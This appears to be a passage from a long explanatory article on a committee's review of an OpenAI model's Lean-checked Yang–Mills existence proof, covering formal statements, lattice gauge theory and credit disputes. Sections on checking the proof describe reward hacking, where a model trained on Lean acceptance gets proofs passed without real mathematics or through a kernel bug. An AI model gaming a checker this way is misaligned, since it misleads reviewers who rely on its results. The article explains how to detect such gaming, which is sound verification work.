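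There are at least two ways to close a gap like this. One is to require every correlation function to be a limit of averages over lattice configurations with gauge group G. The averages would use the standard lattice version of the weight exp(−S), and g² would have to fall to zero at the rate that asymptotic freedom predicts. This would prevent anyone from declaring three copies of electromagnetism to be the SU(2) theory. But it would not show that the interaction survives the limit, and the scalar field's interaction does not.

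The reviewer could instead describe the finished theory without mentioning a lattice, by requiring a field that corresponds to Tr F² and the formula with the squared logarithm at short distances. This is closer to what Jaffe and Witten wrote, but harder to prove, because one has to know the correlation functions accurately enough to detect a logarithm. A theorem that met both conditions would be much more convincing than one that met either alone.

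The submission passed the harder tests, so OpenAI's model seems to have built the right theory and stated only some of its properties. A theorem can also be weak because its author built the wrong object, but in that case adding the missing properties makes the theorem false.

Relying on a company's own choice of theorem is risky. A Lean expert who downloaded the original files and confirmed that Lean accepted them would have learned only that a slightly inadequate theorem was true. If the expert had then told the public that OpenAI's claim was correct, the statement would have been right mostly by luck.

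The same problem can arise between the Lean version and the informal proof, which Douglas and colleagues were also comparing. If the informal proof contains a stronger theorem than the Lean version, the extra part has not been checked by computer, even though both have the same title. People who cite the result later will mostly read the informal proof, so they need to know where the two differ.

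The committee wrote its tests after receiving the submission, which is a weakness in its procedure. Reviewers who already know what a construction can do may unintentionally choose conditions that it satisfies. The prize description limits this risk, because Jaffe and Witten wrote it long before any AI system could attempt the problem. But phrases such as "agree at short distances" still leave some choice in how to translate them into Lean.

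Mathematicians can avoid this by agreeing on a formal statement before anyone has a proof. Xena describes an attempt to do so for the Hodge conjecture, another Clay problem, in which contributors have proposed a Lean version for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of problems stated in Lean. The statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, which doesn't yet contain the necessary definitions. That is a lot to read, but people can argue about the definitions now, while nobody's result depends on them. The committee's tests could be a starting point for a similar statement of the Yang–Mills problem, including the mass gap. The next person or company to claim a proof would then know which statement they had to prove.

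### How the result compares with the prize description

SecurityLab reports that the committee considers the existence half of the prize problem solved. If so, OpenAI's result meets every requirement for existence. But the evidence is more direct for some requirements than for others, because Douglas and colleagues did not go through the prize description item by item in their 25 November statement.

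| Item | Position after the review | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A theory on all of four-dimensional spacetime | Met | The committee's verdict on pure Yang–Mills theory |
| Every compact simple gauge group | Met by implication; no separate test reported on 25 November | SecurityLab's account of the overall verdict |
| Osterwalder–Schrader or Wightman axioms | Met by implication; no separate test reported on 25 November | SecurityLab's account of the overall verdict |
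| Local fields that match expressions in F | Met, if the stronger tests covered it | Douglas and colleagues on the theory's identity |
| Short-distance behaviour that agrees with asymptotic freedom | Met, if the stronger tests covered it | Douglas and colleagues on the theory's identity |
| Mass gap | Not met | SecurityLab |
| A unique infinite-volume limit | Not established, but the prize does not require it | SecurityLab |

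A reader who needs only one item can check it in the formal statement, though some are much easier to check than others. The range of gauge groups should appear near the top, as either "for every compact simple group G" or the name of a particular group. To check the axioms, a reader has to compare five definitions, including the growth condition from 1975, with the published ones. The short-distance behaviour will take the longest, because the reader has to determine how much error the formal version allows and whether a free theory could fit within that error.

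The missing uniqueness result matters more than its place in the table might suggest. To reach infinite volume, one typically takes a sequence of larger and larger boxes. If the correlation functions stay within fixed bounds, a standard theorem guarantees that some subsequence of the boxes gives a limit. But another subsequence might give a different limit, just as the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … has one subsequence that tends to 1 and another that tends to −1. Similarly, a very large container of water at its freezing point could hold ice or liquid, depending on what happens at the walls.

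Jaffe and Witten ask for a theory, so one limit is enough for existence. Physicists who simulate Yang–Mills theory on a computer use a particular series of finite boxes, and they also want to know that their numbers approximate the theory in the theorem. If there were several limits, the theorem might describe one of them and the simulations another. Few physicists would expect this in practice, but to exclude it, somebody would have to prove uniqueness directly or show that distant regions lose their influence on one another quickly enough for the choice of boxes not to matter.

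## Checking the Lean proof and the verdict of 10 November

The committee also had to confirm that OpenAI's Lean code proves the theorem. Mathematicians usually run Lean code written by a person and trust the result. AI-written code needs more care because a company can train a model by rewarding it each time Lean accepts its proof. The model may then learn to get proofs accepted without doing the mathematics, a form of reward hacking.

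Xena describes two opposite reactions to a paper with Lean code. Some people assume it must be correct. Others have heard about reward hacking and a recent bug in Lean, and conclude that passing Lean's check means very little. Xena recommends testing the code with four questions: does the Lean statement match the informal theorem, does the code compile, what does the proof assume, and could Lean itself be wrong? The committee had already found OpenAI's theorem slightly too weak on the first point.

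### Building the code from scratch

Lean checks a proof in two stages. A large program called the elaborator turns the author's text into a proof with every step spelled out. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks each step against the rules of logic. If the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result. As long as the kernel works and the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one, mathematicians can accept a proof from an author they don't trust, including an AI model.

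A reviewer should start with only the source files. Lean saves compiled files so that it doesn't have to check the same proof twice, and an author can send those files with the code. A reviewer who reuses them is relying on whatever happened on the author's computer.

The reviewer also needs the right versions of Lean and its libraries, since code that compiles under one version often fails under the next. The *lgt* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes how a related project on lattice gauge theory handles this. The project's account name, mrdouglasny, suggests that it belongs to Michael Douglas of the committee. One file fixes the Lean version at 4.29.0, and another records the exact version of every library. The command `lake build` then downloads the libraries and checks the code. Besides Mathlib, the project uses two smaller packages, one with tools from probability theory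 and one that defines the lattice. A mistake in their definitions could carry over into the main project, so a reviewer has to check those packages too.

Few people have a computer that can do all this for a very large proof. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines long. The author first put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. The computer then ran out of memory. Xena's author told Anthropic that no endorsement was possible until the code had compiled. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

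### What the proof assumes

An axiom in Lean is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. (The Osterwalder–Schrader axioms, despite their name, are properties that the author has to prove.) An author could declare as an axiom that the continuum limit of Yang–Mills theory exists, and derive the rest from it. Lean would accept the code and the "sorry" count would be zero, but the hardest part of the proof would be missing.

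Fortunately this is easy to detect. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, however deep in the code it is. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a software company's guide to OpenAI's August release, Mathlib rests on three:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
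- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same object, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty.

Mathematicians use all three routinely, so a reviewer can ignore them and ask about anything else on the list. Unfinished steps appear there because Lean treats each "sorry" as an assumption. The list also shows any use of `native_decide`, a shortcut that settles a question by running a compiled program. The shortcut isn't necessarily wrong, but a reviewer who accepts it has to trust Lean's compiler as well as the much smaller kernel.

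An extra axiom can also be a placeholder for a result to be proved later. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues' Lean treatment of the free field relied on some assumed results when it was published. They and other Lean users later proved those results or found ways around them, and the proof now needs only Lean and Mathlib. A company in a hurry could release a proof while it still rests on such assumptions, so the list of axioms matters even if nobody has tried to cheat.

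The command does not list the conditions that an author writes into the theorem. A theorem such as "If the continuum limit exists, then Yang–Mills theory exists" might have a short proof with no unusual axioms. Authors can also put an assumption inside a definition, where it is harder to notice.

For this reason, "no axioms and no sorry" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Washburn (2025), in *New Member*, a post on the Lean community's forum, used almost those words to describe a 9,250-line proof of both halves of the Yang–Mills problem, on which he asked for feedback. His code derived the result from four constants in his own framework, Recognition Science, and its main theorem was about objects that satisfy a condition named `is_pure_su3_ym`. A reader would have had to read that definition and the project's roughly 4,000 lines of foundations to learn whether the theorem was about Yang–Mills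 theory. The name also refers only to SU(3), whereas the prize problem covers every compact simple group.

### Definitions that don't match their names

A short example shows how a theorem can pass the tests for axioms and unfinished steps and still be worthless.

```
import Mathlib

def HasMassGap (energies : Set ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∃ Δ : ℝ, ∀ E ∈ energies, E = 0 ∨ E ≥ Δ

theorem mass_gap (energies : Set ℝ)
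    (h : ∀ E ∈ energies, E ≥ 0) : HasMassGap energies :=
  ⟨0, fun E hE => Or.inr (h E hE)⟩
```

Under this definition, a theory has a mass gap if there is a number Δ such that every possible energy is either zero or at least Δ. The theorem is that every theory without negative energies has a mass gap. The last line proves it by choosing Δ = 0.

The author forgot to require Δ to be greater than zero. Without that condition, even electromagnetism has a "mass gap". Someone skimming the code could miss the error because the name is familiar, the formula looks almost right and Lean accepts the proof.

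The same thing happens in serious projects. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* describes an attempt to state the Clay problems formally, including its defects. In the Yang–Mills statement, the gauge field A and its curvature F are separate pieces of data, so F doesn't have to equal dA + A∧A. The Lie algebra, which should describe very small turns in the gauge group, has no bracket, the operation that measures how much the order of two turns matters. Yang–Mills theory differs from electromagnetism because that order matters.

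The statement has problems with relativity too. It uses the right terms, but its definitions don't connect them. The Poincaré group should consist of the symmetries of special relativity, but the statement accepts any group in its place and doesn't relate that group to the operator that measures energy. A two-dimensional toy model is enough to satisfy the existence part.

The same project contains a good way to find such mistakes. Its version of the Hodge conjecture uses a map that relates geometric shapes to more abstract objects, but the map is defined so loosely that it can be set to zero. The project includes a test file about this defect. A reviewer can test any suspicious definition in the same way, by trying to satisfy it with an example that it should exclude. If Lean accepts the example, the definition is too loose.

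The file with Axiom's theorem on finite simple groups imports more than 250,000 lines, but a reader only has to study the small fraction that contains the essential definitions, because Lean has checked the proofs in the rest. Definitions from Mathlib need less scrutiny because human experts have already reviewed them.

### Why a second checker is worthwhile

These tests all depend on the kernel working correctly. Xena links to a report of 1 August 2026 by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, about a soundness bug in the kernel, a mistake that lets it accept an invalid proof.

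Even one such proof is serious, because a contradiction can be used to prove anything. If 0 = 1, for instance, multiplying both sides by any number shows that the number is zero. All numbers are then equal, and every equation between numbers is true. By the rules of logic, every other statement follows too, including that Yang–Mills theory exists.

A person writing an ordinary proof is unlikely to hit a kernel bug by accident. The danger is greater with a model that makes a huge number of attempts and gets a reward whenever Lean accepts one. The model doesn't need to understand the bug, because an attempt that happens to exploit it gets the same reward as a real proof.

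OpenAI finished the Lean version of its Yang–Mills proof in October, so it had time to use a repaired version of Lean. A reader can check whether it did by comparing the project's Lean version number with that of the first repaired release. Even a repaired version could still contain bugs that nobody has found.

A second checker may catch a false proof that the first one accepts. One program exports all the definitions and explicit proofs in a simple format, and a separately developed checker, such as the Rust program Nanoda, goes through them from the beginning. To pass both checkers, a false proof would have to exploit a bug that they share, or a different bug in each. That is possible, since both checkers implement the same complicated rules, but it is much less likely than a bug in one of them.

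The tool lean4checker runs Lean's own kernel again on compiled files. This can catch files that someone has tampered with, but it doesn't protect against a bug in the kernel, which would produce the same wrong answer both times. No checker, even an independent one, would reject the mass-gap theorem above, because its proof is logically valid.

Another tool, Comparator, helps keep the theorem separate from the AI's code. A reviewer puts the statement in a short file and leaves out the proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement and uses only the axioms the reviewer allows. OpenAI seems to have prepared at least part of its October mathematics release for Comparator, since a Lean file that Xena links to is in a folder called "ComparatorChallenges". The main advantage for a committee is that it can write the short file itself, so the company has no control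 over which theorem is checked.

### What the committee checked

According to SecurityLab's account of the finished review, the experts made the comparisons that Douglas and colleagues had described on 3 November, and also checked the dependencies and whether the code worked. "Dependencies" could mean the libraries that the project uses or the axioms and earlier results behind its main theorem, and a careful review has to cover both.

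The committee relied on Lean to check the logic of the proof and concentrated on what the theorem meant. This was the right use of the few weeks they had, because as physicists they were better qualified than most Lean users to judge a definition of Yang–Mills theory, but not to look for a bug in Lean's kernel.

SecurityLab does not mention a second checker among the committee's tests. Anyone who wants that extra assurance can run one, because the committee has put the code on the software-sharing site GitHub, in the repository YM under the account yang-mills-group. The same account has also given access to the other Lean proofs and the informal ones since 25 November.

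The verdict relies on the committee's own check. An outside check by the Lean community, like the one for the Riemann hypothesis, would be more useful than a few more physicists' signatures because it would cover the area where the committee had the least experience. It should include the Lean version, the list of axioms behind the final theorem, and the name of any second checker, so that others can use it.

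### Using Astra to read the code

The reviewers studied the code with the help of Astra, an OpenAI model. In August, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the Astra model family its next major release. An internal version had produced the ten proofs, so the committee was using a model from a family that had already done research mathematics.

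A long Lean proof can contain thousands of intermediate results, often with names that mean little to anyone but their author. A model can find every place where the proof uses a certain estimate, trace a definition through several layers of others, or find the page of the informal proof matching a piece of code. Douglas may already have been used to working this way. His apparent lattice project contains records of past reviews, in files whose names begin with "codex-review", presumably after OpenAI's programming tool Codex.

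Astra and the proof came from the same company, and how much this matters depends on what the reviewer asks Astra to do. If Astra reports that a definition is too loose, it can support the report with an absurd example in Lean. The kernel will check whether the example satisfies the definition, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust Astra.

If Astra reports that the definition is fine, the reviewer has much less evidence to work with, because Astra may have missed the problem. Summaries in English are risky for the same reason. A fluent explanation of a 50-page argument is hard to verify and can make reviewers think they understand the argument better than they do. So it is safer to use Astra to find faults in the code than to explain it, though the committee probably needed both.

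While the proof was still private, using another company's model would have meant uploading the proof to one of OpenAI's competitors, such as Anthropic, whose employee Alpöge was working on the same question. The committee could have avoided this by downloading a model and running it on its own computers, but the best models of that kind were some months behind.

### The verdict

On Monday 9 November the committee announced that it would put the proof on GitHub the next day, so for this release it kept its promise to give a full day's notice. Lausson (2026) reported the announcement in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* and warned that a piece was still missing. He probably meant the 1,147 pages of written material, which he had said the week before would have to wait.

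The committee published the Lean proof and its third statement on 10 November. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, describes the statement as a positive assessment of the mathematical construction that also pointed to several unresolved questions. According to SecurityLab, the committee concluded that the model had rigorously constructed pure quantum Yang–Mills theory in four-dimensional spacetime. The proof starts from a lattice and proceeds to continuous spacetime, a stage where earlier attempts had run into serious trouble. Two weeks later, Douglas and colleagues wrote that they had "checked and reported on the first OpenAI submission" and that it had passed their stronger tests.

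OpenAI's model has therefore proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Lean has checked the proof, and experts have checked that the theorem is about the right theory.

The verdict of 10 November covers only "pure" Yang–Mills theory, which has no quarks and so leaves out much familiar physics. Antipov gives the example of pulling a quark away from an antiquark. The field between them forms something like a stretched string, which stores more energy as it gets longer. Eventually there is enough energy to create a new quark and antiquark, and the string breaks into two shorter ones. This is why physicists who smash protons together see sprays of composite particles and never a quark by itself. In pure Yang–Mills theory, the string can't break in this way because there are no quarks to create.

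### A checked proof that people don't yet understand

The committee admitted that it did not fully understand the proof. SecurityLab, which takes this from Scientific American's article *OpenAI's "shepherds" affirm blockbuster physics result*, adds that even experienced physicists had not managed to work through all of the model's reasoning.

The admission does not weaken the case that the theorem is true. The committee had to understand the theorem's statement, which is far shorter than the proof, but could leave checking the steps to Lean. Referees could not have endorsed a traditional proof of this length without following the whole argument.

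The gap does matter for some of the committee's other work. It is hard to be sure that the informal proof matches the Lean version without following both. It is also hard to say which ideas are new, or whose earlier work the model used, if nobody can yet explain which steps matter most.

Other researchers have had the same experience with much shorter AI-written proofs. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof in quantum information that starts from where his own paper left off, so few people could have been better prepared to read it. He found the model's explanation "interesting but opaque". It stated the problem, made an intuitive leap to the right mathematical object, and then showed by calculation that it worked. Yuen thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have thought to try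 that approach, or what else it could prove.

Quanta Magazine reports a similar situation with a result that Alpöge first publicised, about an object declared impossible in an influential 1996 paper. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI has formally proved a version of the result. Another mathematician, Abouzaid, told the magazine that the formal proof was making people confident in the result, but that the effort to digest Alpöge's proof and connect it to the formal one had "just begun". The 1996 paper now appears to be wrong, so formal checking can help a field that relies on human readers.

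In that case, however, a person could also repeat the work. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago wrote a clearer version of Alpöge's argument and did all the calculations he needed to convince himself. Nobody is likely to do that soon with 1,147 pages on Yang–Mills theory. A more realistic start would be to identify the main estimates and explain how they fit together, leaving routine calculations to Lean.

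Physicists have a practical reason to want such an explanation, because the mass gap is still unproved. Anyone hoping to prove it needs to know how the model controlled the theory at long distances, where the force is strong, and whether those estimates can be improved. Physicists can use Lean to confirm that each estimate is correct, but not to find out which one to work on.

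## How the proof builds the theory, and the earlier work it uses

OpenAI's proof constructs Yang–Mills theory on a grid and then shrinks the grid's cells towards zero. SecurityLab's account of the verdict gives only this outline, but mathematicians have a standard method for this, which Tadeusz Balaban developed in a series of papers in the 1980s. Balaban's method starts with the theory on a fine grid, averages out the smallest distances step by step, and proves bounds that hold at every step. The committee found that the proof depends on earlier work, so OpenAI's model probably used at least part of this method, though its individual estimates may differ.

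### The theory on a grid

Kenneth Wilson introduced the usual lattice version of the theory in 1974. Multiplying the group elements on the four links around a small square gives an element U_p that measures the mismatch there. With no mismatch, U_p = 1. In the weight exp(−S), Wilson used

S = (2/g²) · Σ Re Tr(1 − U_p).

The sum runs over all the small squares, and Re means the real part. As the squares shrink, S approaches the continuum formula.

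For example, the elements of SU(3) are 3 × 3 matrices. If U_p multiplies one component by e^(iα), another by e^(−iα), and leaves the third alone, then Tr(1 − U_p) = 2 − 2cos α. For α = 1 radian this is about 0.92, so when g² = 1 the square adds 1.84 to S and makes the configuration about one-sixth as likely as it would be if the square had no mismatch. A smaller g² makes the penalty larger.

Gauge transformations leave Tr U_p unchanged, so the grid preserves the gauge symmetry exactly. Osterwalder and Erhard Seiler proved in 1978 that it also preserves reflection positivity.

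### How the coupling must change with the grid

Let a be the grid spacing, μ = 1/a, and Λ the scale at which the force becomes strong. To lowest order,

1/g² = 2b₀ · ln(μ/Λ), with b₀ = 11N/(48π²).

For SU(3), N = 3 and 2b₀ ≈ 0.139. At μ/Λ = 1,000 the logarithm is 6.91, so 1/g² ≈ 0.96 and g² ≈ 1.04. Making the grid a thousand times finer doubles the logarithm and halves g².

| μ/Λ | g² for SU(3) | Relative weight of a square with α = 1 | Grid points in a box of side 1/Λ |
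|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 0.17 | 10¹² |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 | 0.029 | 10²⁴ |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 10³⁶ |

Suppose someone refined the grid a thousandfold but left g² at 1.04. The formula would still give μ/Λ = 1,000, so the force would still become strong at a distance of 1,000 grid steps. But each step would be a thousand times shorter, so that distance would be too. With further refinement at the same g², it would shrink toward zero, and the interesting physics would be confined to a point. If g² fell too quickly instead, the distance would grow without bound, and the particles would stop interacting at any fixed distance.

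The formula is only approximate. The next correction changes the rate at which 1/g² grows by about 6 percent when g² = 1.04 and 3 percent when g² = 0.52. These corrections get smaller as the grid gets finer, but so slowly that their total grows without limit. To avoid calculating them all, the author works backwards, fixing the strength of the force at one chosen distance and proving that, for every finer grid, some starting value of g² leads to that strength.

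### Averaging from one grid to a coarser one

Balaban compared theories on different grids using the renormalisation group, a procedure that removes the shortest distances a little at a time.

One divides the four-dimensional grid into blocks of 16 points, two along each side. The blocks become the points of a new grid with twice the spacing. Each link of the new grid should summarise the many paths from one block to the next, so one multiplies the group elements along each path and averages the results.

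The average of several group elements may not be a group element. For example, averaging "no turn" with "half a turn" about a vertical axis sends every horizontal arrow to zero, which no rotation does. The rule therefore has to replace the average with the nearest group element. This works well when the paths nearly agree, but if they differ a lot, there may be several equally near elements. The rule also has to respect the gauge symmetry, so that resetting the clocks on the fine grid resets them consistently on the coarse one.

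Each coarse configuration then gets a new weight, the sum of the weights of all the fine configurations that average to it. This step is exact, and a calculation about long distances gives the same answer on either grid. But the formula for the new weights is more complicated than Wilson's. Antipov compares the fields to streams of liquid that form eddies when they meet. The coarse description leaves out the small eddies but still has to include their effect on the larger ones.

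Each step reduces 1/g² by about 2b₀ · ln 2 ≈ 0.097 for SU(3). From the finer grid with μ/Λ = 1,000,000, ten steps make the spacing 1,024 times larger and reduce 1/g² from 1.92 to 0.96, which agrees with the table's value for μ/Λ = 1,000. The finer the starting grid, the more steps it takes to reach a given distance, so the proof needs estimates that hold after any number of steps.

### Bounds at every scale

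The new weight still contains a term like Wilson's, with a slightly larger g², plus corrections that involve larger loops or several squares at once. If every step added an error of the same size, the total error would grow without limit as the grid got finer.

Physicists can quickly predict which corrections are dangerous from each term's dimension, which is the power of energy it carries. In four dimensions, a term of dimension D changes by a factor of about 2^(4 − D) when the spacing doubles. The squared curvature has dimension 4, so it changes only through the slow logarithm in g². The corrections of dimension 6 shrink fourfold at each step, or about a millionfold over ten steps. Their total stays finite, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3.

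A mass for the force's particles would be a term of dimension 2, which grows fourfold at each step. The gauge symmetry forbids such a term, so it is very important that the grid and the averaging rule preserve that symmetry exactly. The same counting explains why a theory built on a square grid can eventually look the same in every direction. The grid's symmetries allow no direction-dependent corrections of dimension 4, so the lowest-dimension ones have dimension 6 and shrink at each step.

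This is still only a physicist's argument. Making it rigorous requires an upper bound on the sum of all the corrections, including those nobody calculates individually, and a proof that terms connecting distant squares decrease rapidly with distance.

The hardest cases are configurations with a large mismatch somewhere, because the usual approximations assume that every mismatch is small. Large mismatches can't be ignored, because a finer grid has far more of them in total, even though the weight of each one is lower. When μ/Λ rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the weight of a square with α = 1 falls only about sixfold, while the number of squares in the box rises by a factor of 10¹².

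They become rarer in any small neighbourhood and usually form isolated islands. Balaban treated the islands separately, using the small weight of each one to offset the number of shapes it could take, and used the ordinary approximations between them. He also had to show that an island on a fine grid doesn't cause problems many steps later, when the grid is much coarser.

### Where earlier attempts stopped

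Balaban carried out this programme for three-dimensional Yang–Mills theory in 1985 and extended it to four dimensions in papers from 1987 to 1989. He worked in a finite volume, on a torus. His main result was that, after a known factor is removed, the partition function Z (the total weight of all configurations) has upper and lower bounds that don't depend on the grid spacing.

That was a major step, but a quantum field theory consists of correlation functions, and each of these is a ratio:

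average of A = (sum of A · exp(−S) over all configurations) / Z.

Bounds on Z restrict the denominator to a range, but they do not show that the ratio converges, since a quantity can stay between 1 and 2 forever without approaching a limit. Jaffe and Witten said in the prize description that someone still had to extend Balaban's results to the averages of gauge-invariant quantities.

This is especially hard for local fields such as Tr F². On the grid, Tr F² comes from dividing the mismatch of a square by a⁴. With μ/Λ = 1,000,000, this multiplies the mismatch by 10²⁴ in units of Λ⁴, and almost all of the result comes from fluctuations at the scale of the grid. The physics at distance 1/Λ contributes only a number of roughly ordinary size. The proof has to subtract the contribution from the grid-scale fluctuations accurately enough that the remainder has a limit.

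In 1993, Jacques Magnen, Vincent Rivasseau and Roland Sénéor instead worked in continuous spacetime and removed very short distances by limiting the field's frequencies. They did treat correlation functions, but only for SU(2) and with an infrared cutoff, which suppresses long distances much as a finite box does. Their frequency limit also broke the gauge symmetry, so they had to add compensating terms and show that the symmetry returned when they removed the limit.

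Neither programme produced a theory on all of spacetime. OpenAI's construction does, and it passed the committee's tests of whether the theory is Yang–Mills, so it must control correlation functions or something equally informative. Balaban's bounds on the partition function Z would not have been enough. Specialists will probably look first at how the proof handles local fields, because this is where it goes beyond the lattice results of the 1980s.

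### Reaching infinite volume without a mass gap

The averaging can't simply continue to large distances. In the lowest-order formula for SU(3), g² is about 3.1 at μ/Λ = 10, about 10 at μ/Λ = 2, and infinite at μ = Λ, but the approximations fail well before μ reaches Λ. To prove existence, one can instead stop averaging at some short distance, where g² is still small, and look for bounds that don't depend on the size of the box.

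Reflection positivity provides one way to find such bounds, called a chessboard estimate. To bound the average of some quantity in a single cell, we reflect the cell repeatedly until copies of it fill the whole box. If there are n cells and the average of the product of the quantity over all the copies is at most Cⁿ, then the average for the original cell is at most the nth root of Cⁿ, which is C regardless of the size of the box.

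A bound like this is enough to find an infinite-volume limit, but not to prove that the limit is unique. OpenAI's proof leaves uniqueness open, which suggests that the model found its limit in this way. Such an argument can also produce a mixture of several vacua, which violates the clustering axiom. A mathematician would then have to split the mixture into parts with one vacuum each and choose one part.

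A standard way to prove uniqueness is to measure how strongly the links affect one another. Roland Dobrushin showed in the 1960s that if the combined influence of all other links on any one link is less than 1, the system has only one infinite-volume limit. For example, if the combined influence is at most 0.5 and comes only from nearby links, a disturbance weakens by at least half each time it passes to the next group of links. After ten steps, less than a thousandth remains, so a change at a distant wall makes almost no difference.

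The same rapid decrease gives the lattice theory a mass gap. The lattice project *lgt*, which appears to be Douglas's, contains a Lean proof that uses Dobrushin's method. According to Reservoir, the project had proved its two main theorems by 4 May 2026, with no unfinished steps and no axioms of its own. The theorems cover the groups U(n) in two or more dimensions, but only for strong coupling. β, which is proportional to 1/g², must be smaller than a limit that is at most 1/(32n).

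For U(3), that upper bound on β is at most about 0.01. If β means 2/g², as in Wilson's formula above, the theorem applies only when g² is above about 190. The continuum limit requires g² to fall towards zero, where neighbouring links constrain one another tightly and Dobrushin's condition fails.

A gap at strong coupling does not always survive as the coupling weakens. The theorem includes U(1), the group of electromagnetism, and Jürg Fröhlich and Thomas Spencer proved in 1982 that four-dimensional U(1) lattice theory has a phase without a gap at weak coupling. A proof of a gap for SU(3) has to use the fact that the order of SU(3) rotations matters, and follow the theory from short distances to those where the force is strong, which OpenAI's proof doesn't do.

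### Tracing the missing credit

The committee reviewed the attribution as well as the mathematics, and on 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited." They did not name the work in that statement. The wording suggests that the main structure of the proof depends on it, not just a minor lemma. "Not properly" could mean that the model omitted the sources, or that it cited them without explaining how much they had contributed.

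Lean can't detect when a proof fails to credit earlier work. In a normal paper, an author who needs one of Balaban's estimates cites it, because proving it again would take too many pages. A complete Lean proof must prove every result it uses that isn't already in a library. It can therefore reproduce decades of somebody's work without needing a citation, and the list of axioms won't reveal the omission.

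Asking the model where it found an idea is also unreliable. A language model learns from an enormous number of texts but keeps no record of which text led to which step, so it may name the most famous paper on the subject even if the idea came from elsewhere.

A reviewer has to compare the proof with the literature step by step. The works below are natural candidates for the missing sources because they contain similar steps and came before the proof by OpenAI's model. The committee did not name them in its statements of 3 and 25 November, and confirming a match would require checking the informal proof.

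| Step | Earlier work to compare | What a reviewer could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the grid | Wilson, 1974 | The same sum over small squares |
| Reflection positivity on the grid | Osterwalder and Seiler, 1978 | The same choice of reflection and the same decomposition of the weight |
| Averaging over blocks | Balaban, 1985 | The same rule for turning many paths into one coarse link |
| Change of g² in four dimensions | Balaban, 1987 | The same expansion for small mismatches |
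| Islands of large mismatch | Balaban, 1989 | The same way of separating and bounding the islands |
| Correlation functions in continuous spacetime | Magnen, Rivasseau and Sénéor, 1993 | Similar subtractions, or a similar treatment of large fields |

Some of these matches would matter more than others. Leaving out the reference for Wilson's formula would mislead few people, because every specialist knows where it comes from. But Balaban made many particular choices in his averaging rule, in a set of papers that few people have read closely. If the same choices appear in OpenAI's proof, coincidence is unlikely, and a reader who doesn't know the papers might credit the model with inventing them.

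Arthur Jaffe is unusually well placed to make the comparison because he worked with Balaban in the 1980s. That work also gives him a personal interest, since their joint papers on related theories use some of the same methods. The committee could deal with this by having someone else check any credit that would go to Jaffe, and by publishing the matching passages side by side.

OpenAI had left it to the shepherds to trace earlier work and called the manuscripts raw data. That term is a reasonable description of an unpolished proof but a weak excuse for missing credit. The company had the manuscript for weeks before the announcement and could have asked a specialist to look for obvious sources. It declined academic credit for its own model, but that does not help the people whose work the model used.

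Douglas and colleagues mention no reply from OpenAI about credit and no corrected version. They released the remaining files "as we received it", with notes on the problems they knew about. People who download the original manuscripts without those notes could repeat the faulty attribution in their own papers. As the committee continues to review the attribution, adding references to individual lemmas would be most useful, because readers could not tell which parts are new from a general acknowledgement of "Balaban's programme".

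### The parallel attempt by Sussman and Alpöge

Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge posted their own unfinished attempt in a public GitHub repository called "Yang--Mills-LLM-experiment". 4gravitons linked to it on 6 November, four days before the committee released OpenAI's Lean proof.

OpenAI dates its model's first proof to September, and 4gravitons concludes that the company had a proof first. This is probably right, since the pair's public work was still incomplete when OpenAI announced a finished proof on 26 October.

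The dates are weaker evidence of who had which idea first. Sussman and Alpöge may have found important steps well before they posted anything, and OpenAI's September date comes from the company itself. After the dispute over Navier–Stokes, OpenAI had a good reason to create better evidence. It could have published a cryptographic hash of the September manuscript, a short string of characters that anyone can compute from the file. The hash would have revealed nothing about the proof, but once the file became public, anyone could have used the hash to confirm that the file had existed in September and had not changed since.

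4gravitons reports the two efforts as a race and doesn't suggest that either side copied the other. The order of publication also makes some kinds of copying unlikely. If OpenAI's September date is correct and Sussman and Alpöge first posted their work later, as its timeline implies, the model can't have used their public repository to find its initial proof. Sussman and Alpöge, in turn, can't have used OpenAI's Lean code in anything they had posted by 6 November, unless someone had shown it to them privately.

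This makes the early versions of the repository useful for tracing credit. If they contain the same unusual steps as OpenAI's proof, a likely explanation is that both efforts drew on the same older papers. A reviewer could begin by searching Balaban's work for those steps. GitHub's history of changes would help, but whoever makes a change can set its recorded date, so the reviewer should also ask for GitHub's own record of when each version was uploaded.

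## Whether to withhold the proof until it was checked

The committee kept OpenAI's proof private until 10 November, so before then hardly anyone outside OpenAI and the committee could compare it with Sussman and Alpöge's repository. Many mathematicians and physicists objected. On 25 November the committee stopped delaying releases, although it still thought a short delay was useful.

### Three results and three release plans

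OpenAI announced three results on 26 October, and its outside advisers recommended a different release plan for each. ITHome's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese article based on The Verge's interviews with researchers, describes the plans.

For the Kakeya conjecture, OpenAI published the model's proof immediately and left mathematicians to organise their own study of it. Mathematicians were well prepared because Hong Wang had helped prove the three-dimensional case, partly for which she won a Fields Medal earlier in the year. Brendan Hassett of Brown University already thought the new result looked well founded, though he had not checked the Lean version.

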